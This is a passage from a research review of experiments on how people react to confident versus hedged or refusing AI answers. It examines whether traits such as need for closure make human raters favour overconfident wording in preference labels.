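In their own forecasts, participants were no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice. In two further studies, they chose between two advisers. When one adviser made an unqualified prediction and the other gave an approximate probability, about 83% chose the one who gave the probability.

Gaertig and Simmons conclude that advisers gain from a confident manner but not from false certainty. This offers limited reassurance about chatbots, because the two wordings that participants marked down, "I am not sure, but I think" and "probably", are the ones most like a chatbot's usual hedges. The result for "probably" is also hard to explain, because the word describes the game rather than the adviser's state of mind and should have done as well as "more likely", which is equally vague.

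Sport may also be an unusually good setting for uncertain advice, since nobody can know the result of a game in advance. The blog post questions whether people really prefer a 95% forecast to a 100% one, and suggests that complete certainty may simply lack credibility. In a talk on forecasting, Rude (2023) suggested more generally that the results on confident experts conflict because people react differently to different kinds of uncertainty. The result of a game is partly a matter of chance, so an expert who gives a probability is describing the world accurately. But someone who says there is an 80% chance that the capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott is admitting a gap in their knowledge, because the answer is already settled. If Rude is right, people will be less tolerant of hedged facts than of hedged forecasts, and much of what raters judge is factual.

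At least for forecasts, people's tolerance of uncertainty is well established. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice …*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 preregistered studies with 17,615 participants. People made a forecast, such as how many points two football teams would score between them, and then saw somebody else's. In ten of the studies this second forecast came from a statistical model, so the results aren't limited to human advisers. Some participants saw only a best guess, such as 45 points, while others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people who saw the range were at least slightly more likely to follow the advice, and in some studies the difference was statistically significant. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that the range let people check their own forecasts, and gave those whose forecasts fell outside it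 a reason to follow the advice.

### When a confident adviser turns out to be wrong

Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes two experiments in which Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues let people discover a speaker's mistakes. In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript. A key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain, and either did or did not make an error about when a thief left a room. Students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one when neither made the error, but less credible when both did. They were as likely to give a guilty verdict when a prosecution witness was uncertain and mistaken as when the witness was sure and made no error.

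In the second experiment of *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from one confident and one uncertain witness. They believed the confident witness more until they learned that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, after which they believed the uncertain witness more. The researchers conclude that listeners infer how well each witness's confidence matches their accuracy. When a witness is wrong about something they claimed to be certain of, listeners have reason to doubt everything else the witness is certain of, but an error the witness had expressed doubt about does little to discredit their other statements. After two more experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney similarly argue that people rely on confidence when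 they have nothing else to go on, and set it aside once they learn how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts.

A dozen students per transcript is a small sample, but later experiments gave the same result with more people. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), 444 online workers chose a partner for a quiz with a cash prize. Some of them read what two candidates had written about their own performance in a practice round. One was confident of having done better than the vast majority of people, and the other expected to have scored below average. At first, 68% chose the confident candidate. After the researchers revealed that both had done badly, 60% chose the cautious one. In a repeat with 201 people and a different quiz, the share choosing the cautious candidate rose from 41% to 64%.

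The remaining participants in these experiments watched videos in which the candidates showed confidence only through posture and tone of voice. In the larger experiment, 69% chose the confident candidate before the scores came out and 67% chose the same candidate afterwards. Tenney and colleagues argue that a confident manner is easy to disown because nobody can tie a relaxed posture to a particular claim. When they linked the manner clearly to a claim that people could check, it no longer protected people who turned out to be wrong. A chatbot has no posture, and anyone can check a plain statement, so a chatbot that states wrong answers plainly should lose credibility with people who discover the errors.

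Raters' preferences therefore depend heavily on whether they discover errors. A rater who chooses without looking up the capital of Mauritania is in the position of Tenney's participants before the scores came out, when they favored confidence by about two to one. Looking it up first puts the rater in the position those participants were in afterward. Raters also have little chance to notice a pattern, because the next comparison usually concerns another topic. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* describes experiments in which advisers who made several predictions could seem more expert by being less confident on average, as long as their confidence varied more from one prediction to the next. A rater who sees one pair of answers to one prompt can't observe that variation.

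Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that language models lose trustworthiness and legitimacy by stating doubtful things very confidently. If so, people could reward confident wording as raters but come to resent it as regular users.

### Hedges in a chatbot's answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested two kinds of hedge on 404 American online workers. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. The first of these groups saw only plain answers. In the second, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in the third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The researchers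 placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. The rest of the text was the same for all three groups.

| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | n/a |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | n/a |
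| Own answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly affected all four measures, while impersonal hedges did not significantly affect any. The people who saw first-person hedges got more questions right than those who saw only plain answers, but they were the least keen to use the system. One of them called it "very non-committal in its answers". If these participants had been raters, their labels might well have pushed the model away from the wording that helped them most.

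This fits Gaertig and Simmons's distinction between unsure advisers and uncertain advice. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed doubt, 21% of people in the first-person group attributed it to the system's own limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often thought the question was hard or the sources conflicted. However, the three groups gave almost the same ratings on a separate scale of trust in the system's ability and integrity.

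The contrast between the two kinds of hedge is also less clear within each group. When Kim and colleagues compared hedged and plain answers seen by the same people, impersonal hedges lowered agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, while first-person hedges lowered it only from 79.5% to 73.4%, which wasn't a significant change. Perhaps first-person hedges made people warier of the whole system, including its plain answers. If so, the average effect on a group reflects people's trust in the system as well as their reaction to each hedge, and a rater who compares two isolated answers would show only the reaction to the hedge.

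In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants each saw answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models, but the experiment mainly tested how people interpret the wording.

The researchers used the AUC to measure how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' normal explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60, and on the multiple-choice questions they generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. Readers therefore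 got very little of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers were likely to be wrong.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models rewrite their explanations to say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People's confidence in the answers rose with each step, for every model and type of question. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Length could partly hide a hedging penalty in ordinary preference labels, because a chatbot that explains why it is unsure writes a longer answer, and the extra length may restore some of the confidence people lose when it hedges.

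The researchers also ran an analysis that kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "not sure" when the probability was low. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, but those were no more accurate than before. Most people couldn't find a better answer even when they had good reason to doubt the model's, so an honest hedge may still feel unhelpful.

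In experiments using the word game Codenames, Xu, Song and Lee found that people don't always prefer more confidence. They report that medium verbal uncertainty did better than low or high on every measure, however accurate the model was. If people prefer a little doubt to none, the average hedging penalty could be negative for a mild hedge even though it is positive for a strong one. A single figure for "hedging" would then depend on the mixture of hedges in the data. These preferences also wouldn't encourage calibration, because a model that always sounded moderately unsure would please these participants whether it was usually right or usually wrong.

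Developers can also show uncertainty without changing the wording of an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 graduates without medical jobs the same kind of task that Kim and colleagues had used. The text of the answers was the same for every group, but the display of uncertainty varied. One group of 48 saw no uncertainty information, a second saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with an uncertainty figure for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

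Highlighting individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, possibly because it made the rest of the text look safer. The other two displays made little difference to agreement but lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw the diagram clicked on a source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information. No display significantly changed how often people were right or how confident they were in the AI's answers. The displays differed in form as well as in detail, so we can't tell whether the level of detail caused these effects. But the results do show that telling people about a model's uncertainty doesn't always make them less willing to accept its answers.

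### Which of these reactions would show up in a label?

These experiments measured different things, and some of their results only appear to conflict. Agreement and estimated probability measure whether people believe an answer. Someone who becomes less confident after reading "I'm not sure" has understood the sentence, and may be grateful for the warning. The drop in agreement that Kim and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that people penalize hedging. Their participants also wanted to use the system less, which is better evidence because it measures how much people liked what they got. Satisfaction with a single answer is an even more direct measure, although people can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

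A choice between two options, made without learning which is right, most resembles a preference label. Two of the experiments include such choices, and the formula that reward models use can convert the percentages into gaps in reward. In Tenney and colleagues' larger experiment, 68% at first chose the confident writer, which corresponds to a gap of ln(68/32), or about 0.75, in favour of confidence. In Gaertig and Simmons's studies, 83% chose the adviser who gave a probability, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.6 in favour of uncertainty.

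In both cases the options differed in content, so neither figure is an estimate of *a*. Tenney's cautious candidate predicted a below-average score, which is a good reason to choose someone else. Gaertig and Simmons's adviser gave extra information by stating a probability, which the other adviser did not do. The people choosing also had their own money at stake, whereas a rater usually judges answers to somebody else's question.

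The two figures show that the average preference can go either way. People marked down "I am not sure" and were less inclined to use Kim's hedging system. Both results suggest that raters penalize a first-person hedge on a factual answer they don't check. None of these experiments measured the size of that penalty, because none asked people to choose between "I think it's Nouakchott" and "It's Nouakchott".

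## Do people who dislike uncertainty prefer confident answers more than others do?

The advice experiments recorded people's reactions to doubt but not their traits, so they can't show whether those reactions vary with dislike of uncertainty. The closest study that recorded both traits and reactions is about refusals rather than hedged answers.

### An experiment with refusals

For *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited 599 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants first rated how well six statements from the need-for-closure scale described them. The statements included the items about disliking uncertain situations and questions with many possible answers, and others about routine, relief after a decision, and irritation with people who disagree with a group.

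Each participant then saw 18 questions, one at a time, each with an AI system's response. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and included what happens if you swallow gum and whether spicy food can cause ulcers. The researchers had used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a true and a false answer to every question. Each answer was two short, plain sentences, and the researchers prompted the models to keep the false ones believable.

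One group saw nine true and nine false answers. The other four groups saw either two or four refusals ("I'm unable to answer that question"), and the rest of their answers were split evenly between true and false. Two of these groups saw refusals with no reason. In the other two, the system said either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with every response from 1 to 5. They also rated the accuracy of every response except the refusals.

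Satisfaction averaged about 3.8 for true answers, about 3.0 for false answers, and just over 1.2 for refusals without a reason. Participants had some idea which answers were wrong, since they rated the accuracy of true answers at about 3.9 and that of false ones at about 3.1, but they still found false answers much more satisfying than refusals. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals to 1.9 when there were only two refusals, but made no significant difference when there were four.

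Nahar and colleagues expected people with a high need for closure to show a wider gap between answers and refusals. The table shows how this gap and three others varied with the trait. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average score.

| Gap, in points on a five-point scale | Low need for closure | Average | High need for closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction: answers minus refusals | 1.96 | 1.94 | 1.93 |
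| Satisfaction: true minus false answers | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Perceived accuracy: true minus false answers | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Overall rating: system that never refused minus systems that did | −0.24 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Participants strongly disliked refusals, but those with a high need for closure rated them no worse than others did. The gap between ratings of answers and refusals hardly changed with need for closure. In the formula *a* + *s* × *z*, the average penalty *a* is 1.94 points and the trait slope *s* is about −0.02. The published confidence intervals imply that *s* is unlikely to be above 0.06, which is about 3% of *a*.

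### Could the experiment have missed a trait slope?

Bare refusals received an average rating of 1.2 on a scale that starts at 1. Every rating above 1 adds at least one point to the total, so at least three-quarters of these ratings must have been 1. People with a high need for closure therefore had almost no room to rate bare refusals lower than other people did.

That doesn't fully explain the result. High scorers could also have widened the gap by giving definite answers higher marks, which had plenty of room to rise. Refusals also had more room to fall in the group that saw two of them with reasons, where the average was 1.9. Even so, the researchers found no sign that the trait's effect on the gap between answers and refusals differed from group to group. But the group that saw reasons had only 120 people, who rated two refusals each, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest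 slope there. The short questionnaire is less likely to explain the result, because its reliability of .76 would shrink a true slope by only about 13%.

A bigger problem is that refusing to answer is different from hedging. Someone who asks what happens if you swallow gum learns nothing from a refusal, which would annoy almost anyone. A hedged answer gives the information with some doubt, so raters have more reason to differ. One could also argue that people with a high need for closure are supposed to hate refusals, which leave the question completely open, so if the trait makes no difference there, it should matter even less for a mild "I think". The first argument seems stronger, because if nearly everyone dislikes refusals, the trait can explain little of the difference between raters, but only an experiment with hedges could settle which is right.

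Participants also rated responses one at a time, whereas raters whose choices train models compare two answers and have to pick one. Someone who slightly dislikes hedges might give "It's Nouakchott" and "I think it's Nouakchott" the same satisfaction score but still pick the first when comparing them. The null result is therefore fairly good evidence about refusals but weak evidence about hedges.

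### A system that always answers

After the 18 responses, participants rated the system overall on 13 items, such as how competent, trustworthy and useful it was. On average, the five groups gave similar ratings. But people with a high need for closure rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that refused. People with a low need rated it 0.24 points lower, although that difference wasn't significant. This pattern resembles the hypothetical pool of raters in which *a* is zero and *s* is positive.

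Nahar and colleagues conclude that people with a high need for closure judged refusing systems more negatively, but most of the difference in their group averages was in ratings of the system that never refused. Its average rating rose from 3.06 among low scorers to 3.64 among high scorers, while the average for the refusing systems barely changed, from 3.30 to 3.23. High scorers seem to have liked a system that always had an answer more than low scorers did, even though half of its answers were false. However, only 121 people used that system. Four refusals also did no more harm than two at any level of the trait, which is odd if refusals cause the effect. The finding should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

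Need for closure was more clearly related to participants' stated opinions than to their ratings. Participants rated their agreement with six statements such as "I find it frustrating when AI systems refuse to answer". Average agreement rose from about 2.9 among people with a low need for closure to 3.3 among those with a high need. It didn't rise in the group that saw two refusals with reasons, perhaps because learning that the sources conflict provides some closure. People with a high need for closure said they disliked refusals more than others did, but they didn't give lower ratings to the refusals they saw. Evidence from opinions alone may therefore exaggerate the trait's effect on labels.

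### Raters who overlook errors

The trait had a clearer effect on how well people told true answers from false ones. People with a low need for closure rated true answers 0.93 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.72 points for people with a high need. People with a high need didn't rate answers as significantly more or less accurate overall, so a habit of rating everything highly doesn't explain the narrower gap. Their satisfaction also differed less between true and false answers.

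This could make a model overconfident even if these raters had no special dislike of hedging. Plain wording scores better than hedged wording when the model's chance of being right is above L/(G + L), where G is what a plain statement gains on a correct answer and L is what it loses on a wrong one. But a rater can only mark down the errors they notice. Suppose a rater notices a share *d* of wrong answers and treats the rest as if they were correct. If L₀ is the loss when the rater notices, the average loss on a wrong answer is

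$$L = d \times L_0 - (1-d) \times G$$

and plain wording scores better on average when

$$p > 1 - \frac{G}{d\,(G + L_0)}$$

If a rater penalizes an unhedged error they notice three times as much as they reward an unhedged correct answer, and they notice every error, the model should drop its hedges only when it is more than 75% sure. If they notice half the errors, the threshold falls to 50%. A rater with the same tastes who notices 23% fewer errors than that, in line with the narrower accuracy gap among high scorers, notices about 39% of errors, and the threshold falls to 35%. If a rater notices fewer than 25% of errors, the model always does better without hedges. These figures are only illustrative, because an accuracy gap on a five-point scale doesn't translate directly into a share of errors noticed. But they show how a moderate difference in noticing errors could matter as much as a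 difference in taste.

The reason for the narrower gap is unclear. Someone who has "frozen" on a popular myth may find the true answer less convincing than a false one that fits the myth. High scorers may also have known less about the topics, and the statistical model didn't include education or prior knowledge. If lack of knowledge explains the gap, choosing raters with a low need for closure would be an indirect way of choosing well-informed ones. Need for closure also didn't significantly predict accuracy in Rautu's evidence-gathering tasks, which gives some reason for caution.

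### Advisers and their authority

Some research on advice suggests that people with a high need for closure pay less attention to its quality. *The epistemic bases of changes of opinion and choices* (Pica, Milyavsky and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which these people were influenced more by an adviser's authority, and less by how good the advice was, than people with a low need. Kruglanski, whose theory predicts this, was one of the researchers.

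*The Effects of Need for Cognitive Closure and Advice Quality* (Yang and Li, 2022) reports a similar pattern among 145 Chinese students with no trading experience. The students predicted the prices of 30 stocks, saw an adviser's prediction for each and then revised their own. The adviser was right either 80% or 60% of the time. All students had 15 seconds for each prediction, but half saw a countdown, which the researchers used to raise need for closure. Students without the countdown gave more weight to the better adviser, while those who saw it gave both advisers about the same weight.

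This is weak evidence. The standard measure of advice-taking showed no effect, and the pattern appeared only on a logarithmic version that Yang and Li introduced, where it explained 0.2% of the variation. They also treated more than 4,000 predictions from only 145 people as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Students under the countdown rated the advisers' accuracy much as the others did, so they did notice which adviser was better. And a countdown creates a temporary state, so even a solid effect wouldn't show whether people who generally dislike uncertainty prefer confident answers more than others do.

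Authority should matter less to a rater than to an investor, because the two answers being compared usually come without names and often from the same model. But if people infer expertise from confident wording, as Price and Stone's students did, the more confident answer may seem to come from the greater authority. People with a high need for closure would then favour it more than others do. This is a reasonable prediction from Pica and colleagues' results, although their experiments concerned the authority people ascribed to an adviser, not the wording of the advice.

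People with a high need for closure don't trust every source, however. *Trusting others* (Acar-Burkay, Fennis and Warlop, 2014) reports six studies in which people with a high need for closure trusted close friends more and strangers less, while closeness made little difference to people with a low need. In the last study, participants received feedback on how trustworthy the other person had been, and only those with a low need for closure adjusted their trust.

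Many participants in Tenney's quiz experiments abandoned a confident candidate after learning that the candidate had done badly. If Acar-Burkay and colleagues' finding extends to chatbots, people with a high need for closure would be slower to make that switch, and showing these raters a model's past mistakes would change their labels less. Those who already distrust chatbots might equally hold on to that distrust and keep marking down confident answers. Whether the trait leads raters to favor confident answers would therefore depend partly on their first impression of chatbots.

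### What people say they want to read

The largest relevant survey is about science news. Ratcliff, Harvill and Wicke (2023), in *Understanding public preferences for learning about uncertain science*, asked 2,008 American adults how they like to hear about research, and gave them the 15-item need-for-closure scale. The researchers identified four preferences:

| Preference | Average agreement (1–5) | Correlation with need for closure |
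|---|---|---|
| Complete information, with caveats and limitations | 4.01 | .09 |
| Hearing about preliminary findings | 3.74 | .18 |
| Streamlined information, with the caveats removed | 3.36 | .31 |
| Hearing only about established findings | 3.27 | .38 |

The moderate correlations of .31 and .38 are the best evidence that people with a high need for closure want more certainty than others do. Need for closure accounts for about 10% of the variation in the wish for streamlined information and about 14% of the variation in the wish for established findings. Simple beliefs about knowledge, such as the belief that medical research can find one clear answer to most problems, predicted these wishes about as well (.42 and .37). Some of what looks like a dislike of uncertainty may therefore come from overestimating how much certainty is available.

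Wanting caveats removed and wanting to hear about uncertainty seem opposed, but they had a slight positive correlation (.12), and people with a higher need for closure tended to want both slightly more. Ratcliff and colleagues point out that wanting to hear about uncertainty isn't the same as enjoying being uncertain. A reader who learns that two trials of a drug gave conflicting results still doesn't know whether it works, but does know where the evidence stands. That may be enough for some people with a high need for closure, while others may prefer a simple conclusion, even a premature one.

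Part of the positive correlation could come from a habit of agreeing with statements. Agreeing with an item in either set indicated a stronger preference, and trust in scientists and membership of a religious community also correlated positively with all four preferences. But such a habit would inflate all four correlations with need for closure by roughly similar amounts, so it can't easily explain why .31 and .38 are so much higher than .09. The difference between the correlations is therefore more trustworthy than their individual sizes.

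Even people with a high need for closure agreed more with including caveats than with removing them. Based on the averages and correlations, someone one standard deviation above the mean on the trait would be expected to score about 4.1 for wanting complete information and 3.6 for wanting streamlined information. At two standard deviations, the scores would be about 4.2 and 3.9. It is easy to agree in a survey that scientists should describe their limitations, so these figures may overstate how much people want caveats, but they don't fit the idea that raters with a high need for closure simply can't tolerate doubt.

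People with a high need for closure might also dislike some hedges and welcome others. They might dislike "I think the dose is 20 mg" because it leaves them unsure of both the dose and the reason for the doubt. They might welcome "The usual dose is 20 mg, but the guidelines differ for people over 65" because it explains the doubt and lets them know what to check. If a study counted both as hedges, these opposite effects could cancel out, and it could find no overall relationship between need for closure and preference for hedged answers.

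### Reactions to doubt in health news

People's opinions about science news don't directly show how they react to it. In an earlier experiment, Ratcliff and Wicke (2022, *How the public evaluates media representations of uncertain science*) showed Americans a news article that presented a discovery in neurogenomics, the study of how genes affect the brain, as either certain or uncertain. On average, describing the discovery as uncertain didn't change people's trust in the scientists, their willingness to take part in such research, or how credible they found the article.

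Readers who had said they liked hearing about uncertainty found the article more credible, and the scientists more trustworthy, when the article described the research as uncertain. The effect was stronger when the doubt came from the scientists who had done the work than when it came from outsiders. Ratcliff and colleagues describe a similar finding, that disclosing uncertainty about COVID-19 vaccines made the source seem less credible only to people who had little wish to hear about uncertainty. A chatbot's hedging resembles doubt from the scientists who did the work, because it concerns the chatbot's own answer.

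So individual differences can change how people react to doubt even when the average reaction is nil. But the preference that mattered in these experiments was the wish to hear about uncertainty, and need for closure correlated only weakly, and positively, with the two parts of that wish (.09 and .18). Through that preference, a high need for closure would make people react very slightly better to disclosed doubt, if at all. Need for closure is more strongly linked to the wish for streamlined or established information, but these experiments didn't test how that wish affects readers' reactions. According to Ratcliff and colleagues, earlier studies found that a general tolerance of uncertainty only sometimes changed people's reactions to uncertain science.

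The same may not hold for a patient whose doctor is unsure, because the patient may have to choose a treatment that day, while a reader of health news can put the article aside. A rater is probably more like the reader.

### No results yet for intolerance of uncertainty

Most of this evidence concerns need for closure. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether people with a high intolerance of uncertainty react differently to confident and hedged answers from an AI. Kim and colleagues compared plain and hedged answers to medical questions but didn't measure the trait. Dinushya, Manoj and Abbas (2026) surveyed employees of IT start-ups and linked intolerance of uncertainty to greater dependence on AI, but their survey doesn't show which wording such people prefer. Someone who constantly consults a chatbot for reassurance might want firm answers or might want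 every caveat.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for AI assistants that have to learn how each user likes to interact. One of its 14 preferences is whether the assistant should show or hide its uncertainty, and the benchmark builds on the idea that users with a high need for closure want it hidden. The researchers clearly label this as an expectation, and the benchmark can't test it because its users are simulations based on characters from two television comedies.

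A planned study may test this directly. *How Information Quality Shapes Trust and Information-Seeking Behavior In AI Chatbot Interactions* (Unlutabak, Velioğlu and colleagues, 2026) is a poster abstract for the Association for Psychological Science's May 2026 convention in Barcelona. The researchers plan to give people clear or vague answers from an apparent AI assistant during a trivia task, and to examine whether intolerance of uncertainty predicts how people react to the vague ones. The abstract reports no results. Vague answers also differ from hedged ones, since "somewhere in West Africa" leaves out information that "I think it's Nouakchott" provides. If participants who dislike uncertainty disliked the vague answers more than others did, they might be objecting to the missing information and not to the doubt.

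## How much do raters' characteristics shape preference labels?

The studies of need for closure collected satisfaction ratings and opinions, not preference labels, so we have to look to research on why raters disagree to learn whether their characteristics affect labels. Much of that research concerns offensive language, where disagreement is easy to find.

### Attitudes predict more than demographic groups

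In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated how offensive and racist 15 online posts were. They also completed seven attitude scales, on subjects such as racist beliefs, free speech, tradition and empathy. For the five anti-Black posts, a rater's average racism rating correlated at −.57 with racist beliefs and .29 with empathy, so those two attitudes explained about 33% and 8% of the variation in those ratings. Gender explained about 3%, and Black and white raters did not differ significantly.

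The 33% is a poor guide to how much need for closure might affect labels. People who deny that racism is a problem will naturally see less of it in a post, so the scale and the rating measure nearly the same thing. Need for closure is a general disposition, more like empathy. Averaging over five posts also removes much of the randomness in single ratings. When Sap and colleagues imitated ordinary labelling, with 173 raters, 571 posts and one question per attitude, the link with racist beliefs was weaker and empathy was no longer a significant predictor.

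Other research on offensive language also found small differences between demographic groups. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reports almost no gap between men and women among 262 raters, and modest gaps by race and age. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) concludes that demographic attributes explain only a small fraction of the variation between individuals. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), a model that predicted individual ratings from demographics was off by 0.79 points on average. Adding the raters' survey answers cut the error to 0.69.

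Some datasets don't let researchers separate the effects of raters' attitudes from those of their demographics. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings of two sets of chatbot conversations, using 173 raters for a set of 990 and 123 for a set of 350. They dropped 19 of the 123 for poor work, leaving 104 ratings of each conversation in that set, compared with three to five in most projects. But they recorded only raters' demographics, so researchers can use the data to find disagreements between groups but not to explain them.

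### A comparison cancels out strictness

A rater's characteristic can change a preference label only if it makes the rater react differently to something that distinguishes the two answers. The trait slope describes this kind of reaction. General strictness doesn't have this effect. A strict rater might score every answer one point lower than other people do, which matters in a dataset of ratings, but in a comparison the rater marks both answers down equally and makes the same choice.

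*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on measuring reliability, analyzes the variation in human ratings of how appropriate language learners' replies were. About 62% of the variation came from differences between the replies and 10% from differences in raters' general strictness. The remaining 28% combined raters' reactions to particular replies with random error. If raters compared two replies instead, the 10% from general strictness would cancel out, and any effect of a rater's traits on how they judge hedging would be part of the 28%.

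*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) probably has the fullest record of raters' psychology of any dataset. It contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful 150 prompts were, along with ten demographic and 21 psychological measures of the raters. Features of the prompts explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings. Raters' characteristics explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model allowed for combinations of characteristics, such as education together with a caring outlook.

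Those two percentages mostly reflect strictness. In a third analysis, the closest parallel to a trait slope, Li and colleagues tested whether some people react more strongly than others to particular content. They found several such effects, all small, but they had condensed the 21 psychological measures into three broad factors, which could hide the effect of a single trait.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes an even larger share to the text. In labels of sexism, differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation, and demographics and random error together accounted for the other 8%. However, the majority verdicts of men and women matched on only 74% of tweets, which is hard to reconcile with the 92% figure.

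A trait that explains little of the variation can still have a slope worth worrying about. Suppose raters compare a plain answer with a hedged version of it, and an average rater prefers the plain one with probability *p*. For a small trait slope *s*, the share of the variation in their choices that the trait explains is roughly

$$p(1-p)\,s^2$$

With an average penalty of 0.4 and a slope of 0.2, *p* is about 60% and the trait explains about 1% of the variation. A rater one standard deviation above the mean would choose the plain version 65% of the time, and a rater one standard deviation below would choose it 55% of the time. If only one pair in ten contained such a contrast, the trait would explain about 0.1% of the variation in the whole dataset. General analyses of rater variance would miss an effect this small, so researchers have to estimate the slope directly.

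### How personal are preferences between answers?

The best evidence on how people rate AI answers, as opposed to offensive posts or harmful prompts, comes from PRISM. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links the ratings of 1,500 people to their demographics, their experience with AI and their own statements of how they wanted AI to behave. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues brought back 530 of these people two years later to test models trained on the original ratings.

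One model learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and another also learned a separate adjustment for each person. Participants talked to both, without knowing which was which, and to an ordinary model with no PRISM training. On a 100-point scale, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points higher than the ordinary one and the personalised model 5.8 points higher. About three-quarters of the personalised model's improvement therefore came from preferences that people shared.

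Participants changing their minds probably doesn't explain why personalisation added so little, since 92% agreed that their 2023 statement still reflected what they wanted. But the personalised model learned from only about 45 ratings per person, so it may have missed real differences. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model may have picked up some personal tastes indirectly, because people with different tastes ask about different topics.

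*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compares groups instead of individuals. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Ranks can move a lot when models are nearly equal, so these figures don't show how strongly the groups disagreed. People under 35 recorded ties in 9.7% of comparisons, and people over 54 did so in 12.5%. If people with a high need for closure record fewer ties, and developers discard ties, these people would supply more than their share of the usable labels. No published study appears to have tested this.

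Studying individual raters requires several people to judge the same pair of answers, because when each pair has one rater, as most did for InstructGPT, nobody can tell an unusual rater from an unusual pair. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a dataset with at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts, and describes it as the first preference dataset with such overlap. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) presents another dataset with many raters per example, who often disagreed about which answer to an open-ended question was better.

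### Personality and individual habits

There is little direct evidence on personality. In *Personality Matters*, Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted 32 students into four personality types and had each work with either GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. "Rationals" found GPT-4 much more helpful and "Idealists" found Claude much more helpful, with differences of 1.3 and 1.4 standard deviations. But only four people of each type used each model, so one or two unusual students could have produced these gaps. The personality test also puts people into categories, although personality varies by degree.

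*PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,200 preferences labelled with the Big Five personality traits. These can't show whether personality affects real choices, because a language model wrote the preferences to match the traits. The researchers assumed, for example, that anxious people want guarantees and predictability. Fifteen human validators mostly found the results convincing, but that shows only that the preferences seem plausible for people with those traits.

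There is better evidence that individuals have lasting habits of judgement, whatever their cause. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each decision. A classifier could identify the annotator from a single judgement and explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Its accuracy rose to 96% when it used an average over 50 judgements and explanations.

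One of the four annotators chose "neutral" most often, meaning that the first sentence neither supported nor ruled out the second. The same person also used the most modal words, such as "might" and "could", to explain decisions. One person can't establish a pattern, but a stable tolerance for uncertainty might look like this in labels. The result also suggests that researchers need many labels from each rater, perhaps more than 50, because a preference label contains much less information than a written explanation.

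As of December 2026, no published preference dataset appears to have recorded need for closure or intolerance of uncertainty. PRISM, DICES and PluriHarms include neither, though PluriHarms covers values, moral views, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI. Twin-2K-500 has need-for-closure scores but no preference labels. Nahar and colleagues' experiment on refusals comes closest, but its participants didn't choose between two answers.

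### Where does judging a hedge fall?

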